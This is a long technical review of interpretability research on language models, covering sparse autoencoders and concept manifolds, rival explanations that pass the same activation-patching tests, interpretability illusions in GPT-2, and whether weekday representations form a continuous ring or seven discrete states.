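Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined this problem with known shapes and with a language model. They distinguish three ways for an autoencoder to represent a shape:

- In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the whole shape.
- In shattering, each feature covers a separate region.
- In dilution, many features overlap, and no small group accounts for the shape.

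The first experiment used 48 shapes, including circles, helices and tori, placed in a 128-dimensional space. Each of the two million training points combined four shapes. The TopK autoencoders trained on this data had 512 features, with between 3 and 25 allowed to be active at once. Capture worked best with about four active features and became worse with fewer or more. The same data could therefore yield a compact group or a redundant family of features, depending on how many the researcher allowed to be active.

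Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of autoencoder on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. They analysed the autoencoders that explained more than 85 percent of the variance, testing concepts such as temperature, age, colours, weekdays and years. Reconstructing a shape took considerably more features than the number of dimensions it occupied, which they classify as dilution. When the concept was years, some features responded to the last digit, and so recurred every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

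Their standard for capture is slightly too strict for some shapes. Feature strengths can't be negative, so two directions can reach only the wedge between them. A circle around the origin therefore needs at least three features, although it occupies two dimensions. More generally, a shape that surrounds the origin in k dimensions needs at least k + 1 features. Allowing one extra feature would not explain the much larger feature counts in Llama, so the evidence for dilution remains good.

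Individual features also differed considerably between autoencoders. When Bhalla and colleagues compared responses only to inputs about one concept, the autoencoders agreed much more closely. They conclude that the autoencoders preserve a shared geometry rather than shared features. Some agreement was inevitable, because every accurate reconstruction must preserve the arrangement of the original activations. But the result shows that different autoencoders can divide the same underlying shape into features differently.

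Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this may explain why steering with one feature often works poorly. Suppose an activation is at 0 degrees on a unit circle and a researcher adds a unit vector at 40 degrees. The result points to 20 degrees, but its length is 1.88, which puts it far outside the circle. To move along the circle, the researcher would have to weaken one feature while strengthening another.

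### Convenience or a claim about the network

A researcher who only wants to reconstruct activations can use either the curve or the features, whichever is more convenient. Features help researchers find an unknown variable, and a curve is easier to use once they know the variable. The choice becomes a claim about the network when someone says that intermediate positions have no meaning, or that the network itself divides character counts into ten categories.

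In Claude, the boundary heads are some evidence that the curve is more than a convenient description, because they align whole sequences of counts and widths with a consistent offset. There is weaker evidence that the ten ranges are units of the network's computation. Researchers could test the ranges by training other types of autoencoder on the same activations. They could also change the count within one range and check whether later layers respond as if it had stayed the same.

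## Perfect patching scores for incompatible explanations

Incompatible explanations of a network can get perfect scores on the same patching test, however many interventions researchers run. The simplest evidence comes from networks small enough for researchers to list the candidate explanations.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then explained the network in two ways, both common in interpretability research.

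The first way is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers on its own, and then work out what each neuron in it does. Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they listed all the ways to describe its neurons as logic gates (such as AND and OR) that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

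The same activations can support different gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of the two inputs, so it is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if a researcher counts anything above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5. If two neurons both hold this sum, either can be interpreted as the OR gate and the other as the AND gate. Both interpretations explain XOR as "OR but not AND", and both fit the activations for all four input combinations.

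The second way is to start with an algorithm and search for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps when patched. XOR, for example, can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these have different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on the XOR network, and both reached an IIA of 1. Together, they had 159 perfect matches to different sets of neurons or activation ranges.

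These counts overstate the problem in some respects. The largest, 45,543 interpretations, comes from the weakest test, which only required consistency with recorded activations. Méloux and colleagues also treat the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but if one layer passes a value unchanged to the next, patching either layer should work and both locations are correct. The finding that two different algorithms both had perfect scores is harder to dismiss, because IIA is supposed to show which algorithm a network uses.

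As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one such match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Joining any of these to all the earlier layers gives a perfect circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least as many.

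Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Language models perform far more than four tasks, so they may have fewer rival explanations than these counts suggest. Nobody can check this by enumeration, because a language model has far too many possible circuits.

Two later papers describe the same gap in general terms. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a network and an algorithm can have more than one valid alignment. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions need not show where the network represents each variable.

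### Matching any algorithm to any network

Distributed alignment search (DAS) only rotates the activations, so it can't isolate a variable that the network encodes in a more complicated way. A researcher might therefore want a more flexible alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that some map will then give a perfect match between any algorithm and any network, under five conditions:

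- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that would lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network and the algorithm both do the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues argue that language models roughly meet the second and third conditions in practice. They prove that, ignoring rounding, the second condition holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights.

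An absurd algorithm for weekday sums shows why the theorem holds. It numbers the days from Sunday = 0 to Saturday = 6 and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 7. It doubles the starting day, adds the number of days to get w, and then subtracts the starting day. For "Two days from Monday", w is 4 and the answer is 3, or Wednesday. For "Four days from Friday", w is 0 and the answer is 2, or Tuesday. If w from the Friday prompt is patched into the Monday prompt, the algorithm predicts 0 − 1, which leaves 6, or Saturday.

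There is no reason to think that a network computes w, but a map can make it look as if it does:

1. Give each activation that a prompt produces a new set of coordinates, chosen so that any single coordinate identifies the activation. This is possible because there are more real numbers than prompts. The coordinate assigned to w then determines w, and the other coordinates determine the starting day.
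2. Swap the w coordinate between the two prompts. No prompt produces the resulting combination, so the map is still free to send it anywhere. Send it to an activation from which the network answers "Saturday".

Repeating the second step for every pair of prompts gives an IIA of 1. The map does all the arithmetic, and the network only turns the final activation into the name of a day.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested maps made from small invertible neural networks. Their first task was to decide, given two pairs of items, whether the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. On a small network with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80 percent, though the task has only two possible answers.

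The exception was an algorithm that copied the first item and then computed the answer in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50 percent. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99 percent on those examples. With 1.28 million examples, it did not get above 55 percent even on the training data. A perfect map may therefore exist but be too complicated for a given tool to learn.

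The second task used Pythia, a family of language models, with prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right answer is Juana, the name that appears only once. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second. With the flexible map, models with random weights reached an IIA of 100 percent at every size tested. These models could not do the task, so the theorem does not cover them. Their patched runs can still give the predicted answer because the map can do the computation that the models cannot.

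The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to do the task around step 3,000 of training. A map with eight layers scored nearly perfectly before training and throughout it. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later, and linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained. A high score with a simple map is therefore better evidence of what the model has learned than a perfect score with a complex one.

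### A patch that opens a dormant route

Restricting the map to rotations still leaves a problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch along a straight direction can work by activating a pathway the network does not normally use.

In a simple example, an activation has two coordinates. The first depends on the prompt, but later layers ignore it. The second could change the answer, but it is 0 for every prompt. Prompt A gives (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0). The network gets its information about the prompt from somewhere else. The table shows the results of patching from A into B.

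| What the patch replaces | Patched activation | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | None, because later layers ignore it |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | None, because it was already 0 |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | None |
| The part along the diagonal | (0, 1) | The second coordinate is now active |

Along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, the two activations differ by √2, so the patch adds (1, 1) to B. The prompts differ in the first coordinate, but the patch changes the answer through the second. DAS searches for directions where patching has the desired effect, so it can select the diagonal even though neither coordinate carries the information in the unpatched network.

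Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, using unfinished sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John handed some milk to". John's name appears twice, so the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier traced how attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and had found no significant role for the MLP (multilayer perceptron) in layer 8. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token position separately. In GPT-2 it has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so changes to its activations along at least three quarters of their dimensions have no effect on later layers.

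They used DAS to find one direction in this MLP and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They then removed the part of each direction that later components ignore, and patched along what was left. For the residual stream, they considered only the three later heads that mainly use this information. The second column gives the average share of the correct name's logit lead that the patch removed, and the third gives the share of patches after which GPT-2 chose the other name.

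| What the patch replaces | Lead removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual-stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction behaves like the diagonal. Most of its effect disappears without the ignored part, and replacing the whole MLP activation slightly helps the correct name. The residual-stream direction passes the same checks. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 (compared with about 0.03 for random directions) with the direction the three heads' attention is most sensitive to. Makelov and colleagues calculated that direction from the heads, not from the model's answers, so the agreement is good evidence that the network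 uses the residual-stream direction.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think these patches reveal facts about distributed representations, and they see no reason to expect a network's activations to avoid directions that later layers ignore.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test of removing the ignored part can reject directions that nobody doubts. Their example is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues that turns an input x into three neurons with values (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second neuron plus the third, which equals x. The third neuron clearly carries the signal, and patching it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output to 5. Removing the ignored part shrinks the third neuron's direction from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4,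 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this shortened direction gives an output of only 1.8.

Most of this drop occurs because the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), is shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues' test patches along the direction of the remaining part, so the vector should be scaled to length 1. The output is then 5 again, and the third neuron passes. But the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 passes too, because the output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), and both candidates point along it once the parts that don't affect the output are removed. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test fails in this network, though for a different reason. GPT-2's MLP writes to 768 dimensions, so the test is more informative there.

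The two groups also disagree about how to measure success. Wu and colleagues regard an IIA of 4 percent as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets 91.6 percent of these sentences right. They add that a patch could remove half of the correct name's lead by lowering its probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, which would hardly matter. In GPT-2, however, the average lead is about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1. Removing 46.7 percent of it lowers the odds to about 6 to 1, a substantial effect for one direction in one layer.

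Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues also made a model output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, but they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to make the model output the donor's answer for that pair, so its success shows little about how the model recalls facts in general.

The remaining disagreement is partly about which coordinates to use. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction look like the genuine one. They also accept that the GPT-2 MLP could contain two active directions whose effects normally cancel, instead of one ignored and one dormant direction. In the two-coordinate example, (1, 0) is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), and the two halves push the second coordinate in opposite directions. Both descriptions give the same result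 for every patch.

They prefer the dormant description because exact cancellation seems unlikely to be common, and because they found directions with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. The second finding is good evidence that the patch's success doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned.

There is little dispute about the main experimental results. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got an IIA of about 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). Méloux and colleagues consider the debate resolved once researchers say what they want from an explanation, because DAS can support prediction and control without describing the network's usual mechanism.

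*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) reopens the question with a case where the explanation is plainly wrong. English verbs agree with their subjects in number but not in gender, so a competent model should continue both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". Suppose one coordinate is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and another, which controls the verb, is −0.5 for every singular subject. Patching from "woman" into "man" along the diagonal direction (1, 1) moves the activation from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes "are". The patch makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb.

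Unlike the dormant direction in GPT-2, the verb coordinate here is active in normal use. *Parasite Features* reports that DAS finds such false features in pretrained models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. This weakens the argument that a successful patch always shows something about the network's own computation. In the simple example, a patch between two "woman" prompts would expose the mistake, because the false rule predicts "are" but the model still answers "is".

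### Which restrictions help

Allowing only linear maps rules out the construction in the theorem, and it is a sensible default when researchers have independent reasons to think a network encodes a variable linearly. But they can't then use a high score as evidence of linear encoding, since the method already assumes it. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may contribute part of the solution.

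Penalising complexity raises the same problem it did in the debate over probes, where researchers never agreed on how to trade accuracy against simplicity. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they ask whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an otherwise different account. A more practical check is to run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights, much as Preacher fitted models to random correlations. If the map scores 100 percent there too, then 100 percent on the trained network is no evidence about what that network learned.

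Testing on new inputs is the best protection against maps that memorise. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing in the Pythia task, the flexible map's IIA on the new names was low. However, testing on new inputs does not protect against dormant routes. Makelov and colleagues tested their GPT-2 directions on sentences with new names, objects and templates, and the MLP direction still removed nearly half of the lead. The XOR network has no new inputs to test, because it has only four apart from noise.

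Researchers could also accept several explanations, as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that give the same predictions. This is reasonable if they only want to control the model's answer with the patch, but riskier if they want to know which component to monitor. In the two-coordinate example, a monitor on the second coordinate would show 0 for every prompt, even though patches that activate that coordinate change the answer.

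These restrictions work better in combination. The direction in GPT-2's residual stream is convincing because it is linear, generalises to new sentences, still works when its ignored part is removed, and matches what the later heads respond to. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because every layer's output at a given token position passes through it, so information can't bypass a patch at that position.

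### What this means for shapes

All these results concern algorithms and where networks carry them out. They don't show that a line and a circle fit the same activations equally well, because the distances between recorded activations stay the same whichever algorithm we choose to explain the network.

The warning about flexible maps does apply to shapes. Like the free projections fitted to dates, a smooth invertible map can arrange seven weekday centroids in any order and shape, using only two dimensions. A shape in such a map's coordinates is therefore no evidence about the network's geometry, even if the IIA is perfect. DAS uses a rotation, which preserves distances and angles, so a shape in a subspace it finds is at least a true projection of the activations.

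A network may not use a shape even if the subspace containing it passes a patching test. Suppose the weekdays form a circle in a plane that has no effect on later layers. In a second plane, all the weekdays share one point, but changes there could alter the network's answer. A subspace that combines the two planes could show the circle and also pass the test. Researchers can check for this by patching each plane separately and then the whole activation.

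The number helix is less exposed to this problem. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to the activations rather than to the model's answers, so the success of patching a direction could not influence the fit. They also replaced the whole activation at the number's token. Their patches can still succeed even if the helix is the wrong shape, since any formula that places the numbers close enough to their real activations should produce the same answers.

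## Weekdays: a ring or seven separate states

Fitting a circle to the weekdays or patching activations between weekday prompts can't show what lies between the days. Engels and colleagues took a first look at these gaps in 2024, and two larger studies followed in May and October 2026. The first steered a model smoothly around the ring, while the second concluded that the ring is better described as seven separate states.

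### A circle found without the calendar

Engels and colleagues found the weekday features through a general search that made no use of the calendar. They sorted the features of a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder into 1,000 clusters by the similarity of their directions, then ranked the clusters by how hard it was to split their activations into simpler, one-dimensional patterns. The clusters for days, months and years all ranked in the top 28.

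The circle appeared along the second and third directions of greatest variation. The first direction tracked how strongly the features responded, which showed up in the plot as distance from the centre, so the whole shape was closer to a cone than to a flat circle.

In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, writing ideal circle points into the activations during weekday sums changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. Editing the plane found by the autoencoder in Mistral's layer 8 also worked, putting the target day's logit 2.01 above the original answer's on average, compared with 2.58 for the plane from a probe trained on the calendar. When both planes were reused in layer 6, the autoencoder's gave a lead of 2.32 and the probe's gave none. This is good evidence that the plane is more than a product of the probe.

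Two further experiments tested positions other than the seven points. In the first, the researchers moved Mistral's activation to 2,100 positions in the plane, from the centre out to twice the circle's radius, and recorded which day had the highest logit. The top day depended mainly on the angle. But a dial and seven separate states would both produce this result, because the top answer can only be one of seven days, so the plane must divide into regions either way. Recording the full probabilities would have shown how abruptly the answer changes at the borders between regions.

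In the second experiment, they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and "very late on Tuesday" and plotted the layer 30 activations. The early version lay closer to Monday and the late version closer to Wednesday, as they would on a continuous dial. They did not test whether these shifts affect the model's predictions.

### Steering along a fitted curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32 and averaged the activations for each correct answer. The seven averages, or centroids, therefore represent the day the model is about to output, not the day named in the question. The researchers reduced the activations to 64 dimensions and drew a smooth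 closed curve through the centroids.

They drew a second curve through the model's average outputs. Each output consists of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. To compare two outputs, they took the square root of each probability, measured the Euclidean distance between the results, and divided it by √2. Suppose the model gives the right day 80 percent and each of its neighbours 10 percent. The outputs for Friday and Saturday are then 0.66 apart, those for Friday and Sunday 0.95, and those for Friday and Monday 1, the maximum. The outputs form a ring because the model gives some probability to neighbouring days.

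Distances along the activation curve correlated at 0.99 with distances along the output curve, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances between the same activations. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the two curves have nearly the same geometry.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both curves are built to visit the days in calendar order. If the seven centroids were all equally far apart, with no ring, a smooth curve through them in calendar order would still have seven segments of equal length. Distances along it would be in the ratio 1:2:3 for days one, two and three steps apart, and would correlate perfectly with distances along any evenly spaced ring. The straight-line comparison doesn't detect roundness either, because straight-line distances on a perfect heptagon correlate at 0.99 with distances around its edge.

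The steering experiments are more informative. For every pair of days, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one centroid to the other in 50 steps, once along the curve and once in a straight line. From Monday to Thursday, the curved path moved the probability through Tuesday and Wednesday. The straight path made it jump between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes moved it onto words that are not days. They scored each path by how far its outputs strayed from the output curve, with averages of 0.34 for the curved paths and 0.93 for the straight ones.

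But the curved path from Monday to Thursday passes through the centroids of Tuesday and Wednesday, so it should produce those days whether or not the gaps between them have any meaning. A stricter comparison would join neighbouring centroids with straight lines. On a regular heptagon, these lines are never more than 10 percent of the radius inside the circle, so the two paths might produce much the same outputs.

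They also worked backwards, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. They did not constrain the search to follow the activation curve, so it could have found a different route. The resulting paths matched that curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight lines, which is the best evidence that the curve is a natural path for controlling the output. The result is less informative about the gaps, because the target path is interpolated between the seven average outputs.

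Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested curves of this kind as a practical tool in *MAxBench*. They picked random points along the curves, including points between days, inserted them into a model and checked whether the text that followed was about the concept. Steering along curves was competitive with the best other methods they tested, though no method consistently did better than prompting the model. A point between Monday and Tuesday passes this check if it makes the model write about either day, so the result supports using the curve to control the model but doesn't show whether the model's representation is continuous between days.

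### The best case for a continuous ring

The gaps between days most plausibly represent uncertainty. When Llama answers "Friday", it also assigns some probability to Thursday and Saturday, so its outputs already vary by degrees. A point halfway between Friday and Saturday could represent an answer that might be either, and steering to such a point produces roughly that output. The gaps could also represent time of day, which the "very early" and "very late" prompts support. On this view, the seven days are just the values that have English names.

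The smooth changes in output are weak support for this view because the steering took place so close to the end of the network. Suppose the remaining layers do little more than turn the activation into logits, and Friday's logit minus Saturday's falls evenly from 4 to −4 along the path. Friday's share of the two days' probability is then 98 percent at the start, 88 percent a quarter of the way along, 50 percent at the midpoint and 12 percent at three quarters. The output would change smoothly even if no ordinary prompt ever produced an activation between the two days. Steering in an early layer is a better test because more of the network then has to process the result.

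### What the two hypotheses predict

Gupta and colleagues used early steering and several other tests for which the hypotheses predict different results. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test | Continuous ring | Seven states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move around the ring at layer 2 | Later activations and output change at a fairly even rate | They change little near each day and quickly between days | Steps |
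| Nudge the activation at each point | Similar sensitivity all the way round | Lowest sensitivity at the days | Seven minima |
| Mention the hour | Later hours lie further round the ring | Hours vary in other directions | 99.8% of the variation between hours lies outside the weekday plane |
| Move halfway to the next day | The predicted hour changes | It does not | Change of less than 0.02 hours |
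| Express doubt between two days | The activation moves along the arc | It stays in line with one of the days | It moves towards the centre |
| Read weekdays in ordinary text | Activations fill the arcs | They form seven clusters | Seven clusters, after subtracting the effect of context |

### Equal steps with unequal effects

Gupta and colleagues steered at the weekday token in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. They avoided calendar sums because these sums force the model to name a day, which could itself make the response discrete. Weekday names receive 74 percent of next-token probability after such a sum but only 2 percent after their sentences.

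When they moved the layer 2 activation around the ring in equal steps, the output hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. This contrast grew from layer to layer, so it does not come only from the final conversion into words. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response. They repeated the experiment on the calendar sums that Wurgaft and colleagues used, and again found steps at the weekday token in layer 2 and a smooth change at the answer position in layer 28. The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different layers and token positions.

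To measure sensitivity directly, they calculated how much a tiny change to the layer 2 activation alters the activation in a late layer. They did this at points all around the ring, from its centre out to 1.6 times its radius. Sensitivity was lowest along what they call spokes, seven lines that run outwards through the weekdays. The table shows how many times more sensitive the network is between the days than at them.

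| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction outside the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The first row is strong evidence in Llama and Mistral, though it largely measures the same steps in another way. The other rows test a more general idea, that real activations lie in regions where a small change in any direction has little effect. The differences in those rows are modest in Llama and absent in GPT-2 XL, where the seven states have much weaker support.

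### Hours, doubts and ordinary text

Gupta and colleagues combined 22 clock hours with the seven days in the sentence "It was {time} on {day}." The main direction in which the hours varied was almost perpendicular to the weekday plane, at 88 degrees. They reproduced the earlier finding that early hours shift a day towards the previous one and late hours towards the next. But the shift was never more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. On a dial that turns evenly once a week, 6.3 degrees is about three hours, far less than the 12 hours between noon and midnight. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

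They then tested whether the position on the ring affects the hour that the model predicts after "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". If the ring is a dial, moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day should change the predicted time by up to 12 hours. It changed the time by less than 0.02 hours, about a minute. Moving the activation the same distance in the direction that separates early from late hours, with the part along the ring removed, shifted the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This second result shows that the experiment could detect an effect, so the first is convincing evidence that Llama represents the time of day somewhere other than along the weekday ring.

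The test for doubt used 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between the two days. As the preference became more even, the activations moved towards the centre but stayed in line with one of the two days. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the average angle from the nearest weekday hardly changed. When the prompt favoured the other day, most activations lined up with that day. The analysis kept the two groups separate so that averaging could not create a false midpoint.

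This test is least clear for neighbouring days, where the continuous hypothesis is most plausible. On a dial, the obvious place for doubt between Monday and Tuesday is halfway between them, but doubt between Monday and Wednesday would strangely fall on Tuesday. The activations formed two clear groups for days two or three apart, but Gupta and colleagues report that neighbouring days were too close together for the groups to separate cleanly. The results therefore count against a ring that represents every kind of doubt by position, but are less decisive about doubt between neighbours.

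The broadest search for activations in the gaps between days used ordinary text. The dataset contained 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens, each ending in a weekday. About a third of them were used to find the weekday plane, and the analysis covered the rest. At first the activations seemed to fill the ring, because those for a single day typically lay 0.65 radii from their centroid, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart.

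To separate the day's effect from that of the preceding text, they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii and seven clusters appeared. The subtraction removes anything that moves all seven days in the same direction, but not a rotation of the ring, which moves days on opposite sides in opposite directions. If late-night contexts had rotated the ring by half a day, each activation would still have been about 0.45 radii from its usual place after the subtraction.

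The excerpts all end in the name of a day, so activations at other words, such as "midnight" or "weekend", might still lie in the gaps.

### Doubts about the sensitivity test

The steps could reflect the special role of weekday names in the output. Steering around the ring greatly changes the logits of those names, even when their probabilities are small. When Gupta and colleagues removed the 14 weekday tokens from the output and recalculated the response, it was much weaker, but the seven peaks remained. They also found the pattern in randomly chosen sets of other words. Weekday names therefore amplify the effect but don't fully explain it.

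It is harder to tell whether low sensitivity marks activations that the network treats as meaningful. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found regions where small changes to an activation barely affect the output, separated by boundaries where they affect it strongly. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations assembled from autoencoder features lack the surrounding region of low sensitivity that real ones have. Both findings support the link between low sensitivity and meaning, but neither shows that every insensitive region contains a distinct concept.

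Steps may also be common when researchers move between any two inputs. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) reports that on a path from one text to another, little changes for most of the way, and then there is a sudden shift. If that also happens with concepts that vary continuously, researchers can learn little about weekdays in particular from the steps between them. The missing control is the same test on such a concept. Gupta and colleagues suggest colour, and acknowledge that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete because there are seven of them.

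Two studies hint at what a continuous concept looks like. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) examined models that process both images and text, using sequences of 11 images that change gradually, for example from yellow through orange to red, and found that the representations of the intermediate images were consistent with continuity. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Following the curve of its activations moved the car smoothly up the hill, while following a straight path gave blurred or ambiguous positions. Both studies had real inputs for the values in between, and the weekday ring lacks that evidence.

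### Calendar order from word statistics

The circular order of the days holds despite all of this. For every curve they fitted, Gupta and colleagues confirmed that the shortest closed tour through the seven centroids visits the days in calendar order. This would happen by chance once in 360 times. The check uses distances between complete activations, so the choice of projection cannot have produced this order.

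A network can acquire this order without representing any continuous quantity. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. The inner product of two vectors approximates how much more often the two words occur together than chance would predict. Karkada and colleagues proved that if this excess depends only on how far apart two words are in a cycle, the vectors consist of sine and cosine waves around the cycle.

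Seven weekdays are enough to show how this works. Suppose the inner product is 1 for a day with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring days, 0.2 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. These values form a 7 × 7 matrix in which each row is the previous one shifted by one place. The strength of the wave with k cycles per week is

λₖ = 1 + 2[0.5 cos(2πk/7) + 0.2 cos(4πk/7) + 0.1 cos(6πk/7)],

which gives λ₁ = 1.35, λ₂ = 0.54 and λ₃ = 0.30. Each wave has a cosine and a sine part, so the slowest one accounts for 1.35/(1.35 + 0.54 + 0.30), or 62 percent, of the variance among the seven vectors. Plotted along the two directions of greatest variation, the days form a perfect circle in calendar order, although the matrix contains nothing about hours or doubt. If all pairs of different days had the same inner product, the three waves would be equally strong and no circle would stand out.

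Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on months, years and US states, but not weekdays, and found that it matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the May study's code, describes that study in *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*. Its account says that "Monday" occurs more often with "Sunday" and "Tuesday" than with other days, as the theory requires. The symmetry can only be approximate, because evenly spaced days would be 51 degrees apart, not 44 to 60, and the forum post *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold* reports that the weekend lies apart from the middle of the week.

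When Karkada and colleagues erased the information about which months occur near each other, the months still formed a circle in the right order in 1,000-dimensional embeddings. Words such as "ski" and "beach" are associated with certain times of year, so they carry the same information indirectly. This explanation assumes that a continuous variable, the time of year, influences which words people write. But a continuous cause does not give the network a representation of every value in between. The embeddings still contain one point for January and one for February, and whatever lies between them belongs to other seasonal words.

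Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show how compression produces a circle from discrete features. They trained a small network to record which of 10,000 words occur in a passage, using only 1,000 dimensions. The months formed a circle because words that often appear together can share directions without causing many errors. In a simpler experiment with 12 features correlated in a cycle, the circle appeared when the network had fewer than six dimensions. With more dimensions, the network stored the features in opposite pairs, and with 12 it made them all perpendicular.

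They call such features "presence-coding", because each one records whether something is present. A "value-coding" feature records a quantity, such as a coordinate. To give an example of value-coding, they trained a network to predict the direction from one US city to another. A linear probe trained on the coordinates of some cities then predicted those of others with an R² of 0.98. No pair of cities occurred more than once in the data, so patterns of co-occurrence can't explain the network's map of the cities. They suggest distinguishing the two kinds of feature by checking whether an arrangement reflects how often its items occur together.

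Wurgaft and colleagues object that statistics from training can't explain shapes that form within a single prompt. They gave Llama long random walks on a grid whose squares were labelled with arbitrary words, and its activations came to reflect the grid. But the walk supplies new statistics, because words from neighbouring squares follow each other in the prompt. The experiment shows that a model can learn such an arrangement quickly, but not that points between the squares have a meaning.

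The test that Prieto and colleagues propose can't settle the question for weekdays by itself, because the calendar and word statistics predict the same order. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training small models on text where the order suggested by which days occur together differs from the order needed for calendar sums. If the centroids followed the word statistics, the ring would need no explanation in terms of time. If they followed the sums, the network would have arranged the days for calculation, although that arrangement could still consist of seven separate states.

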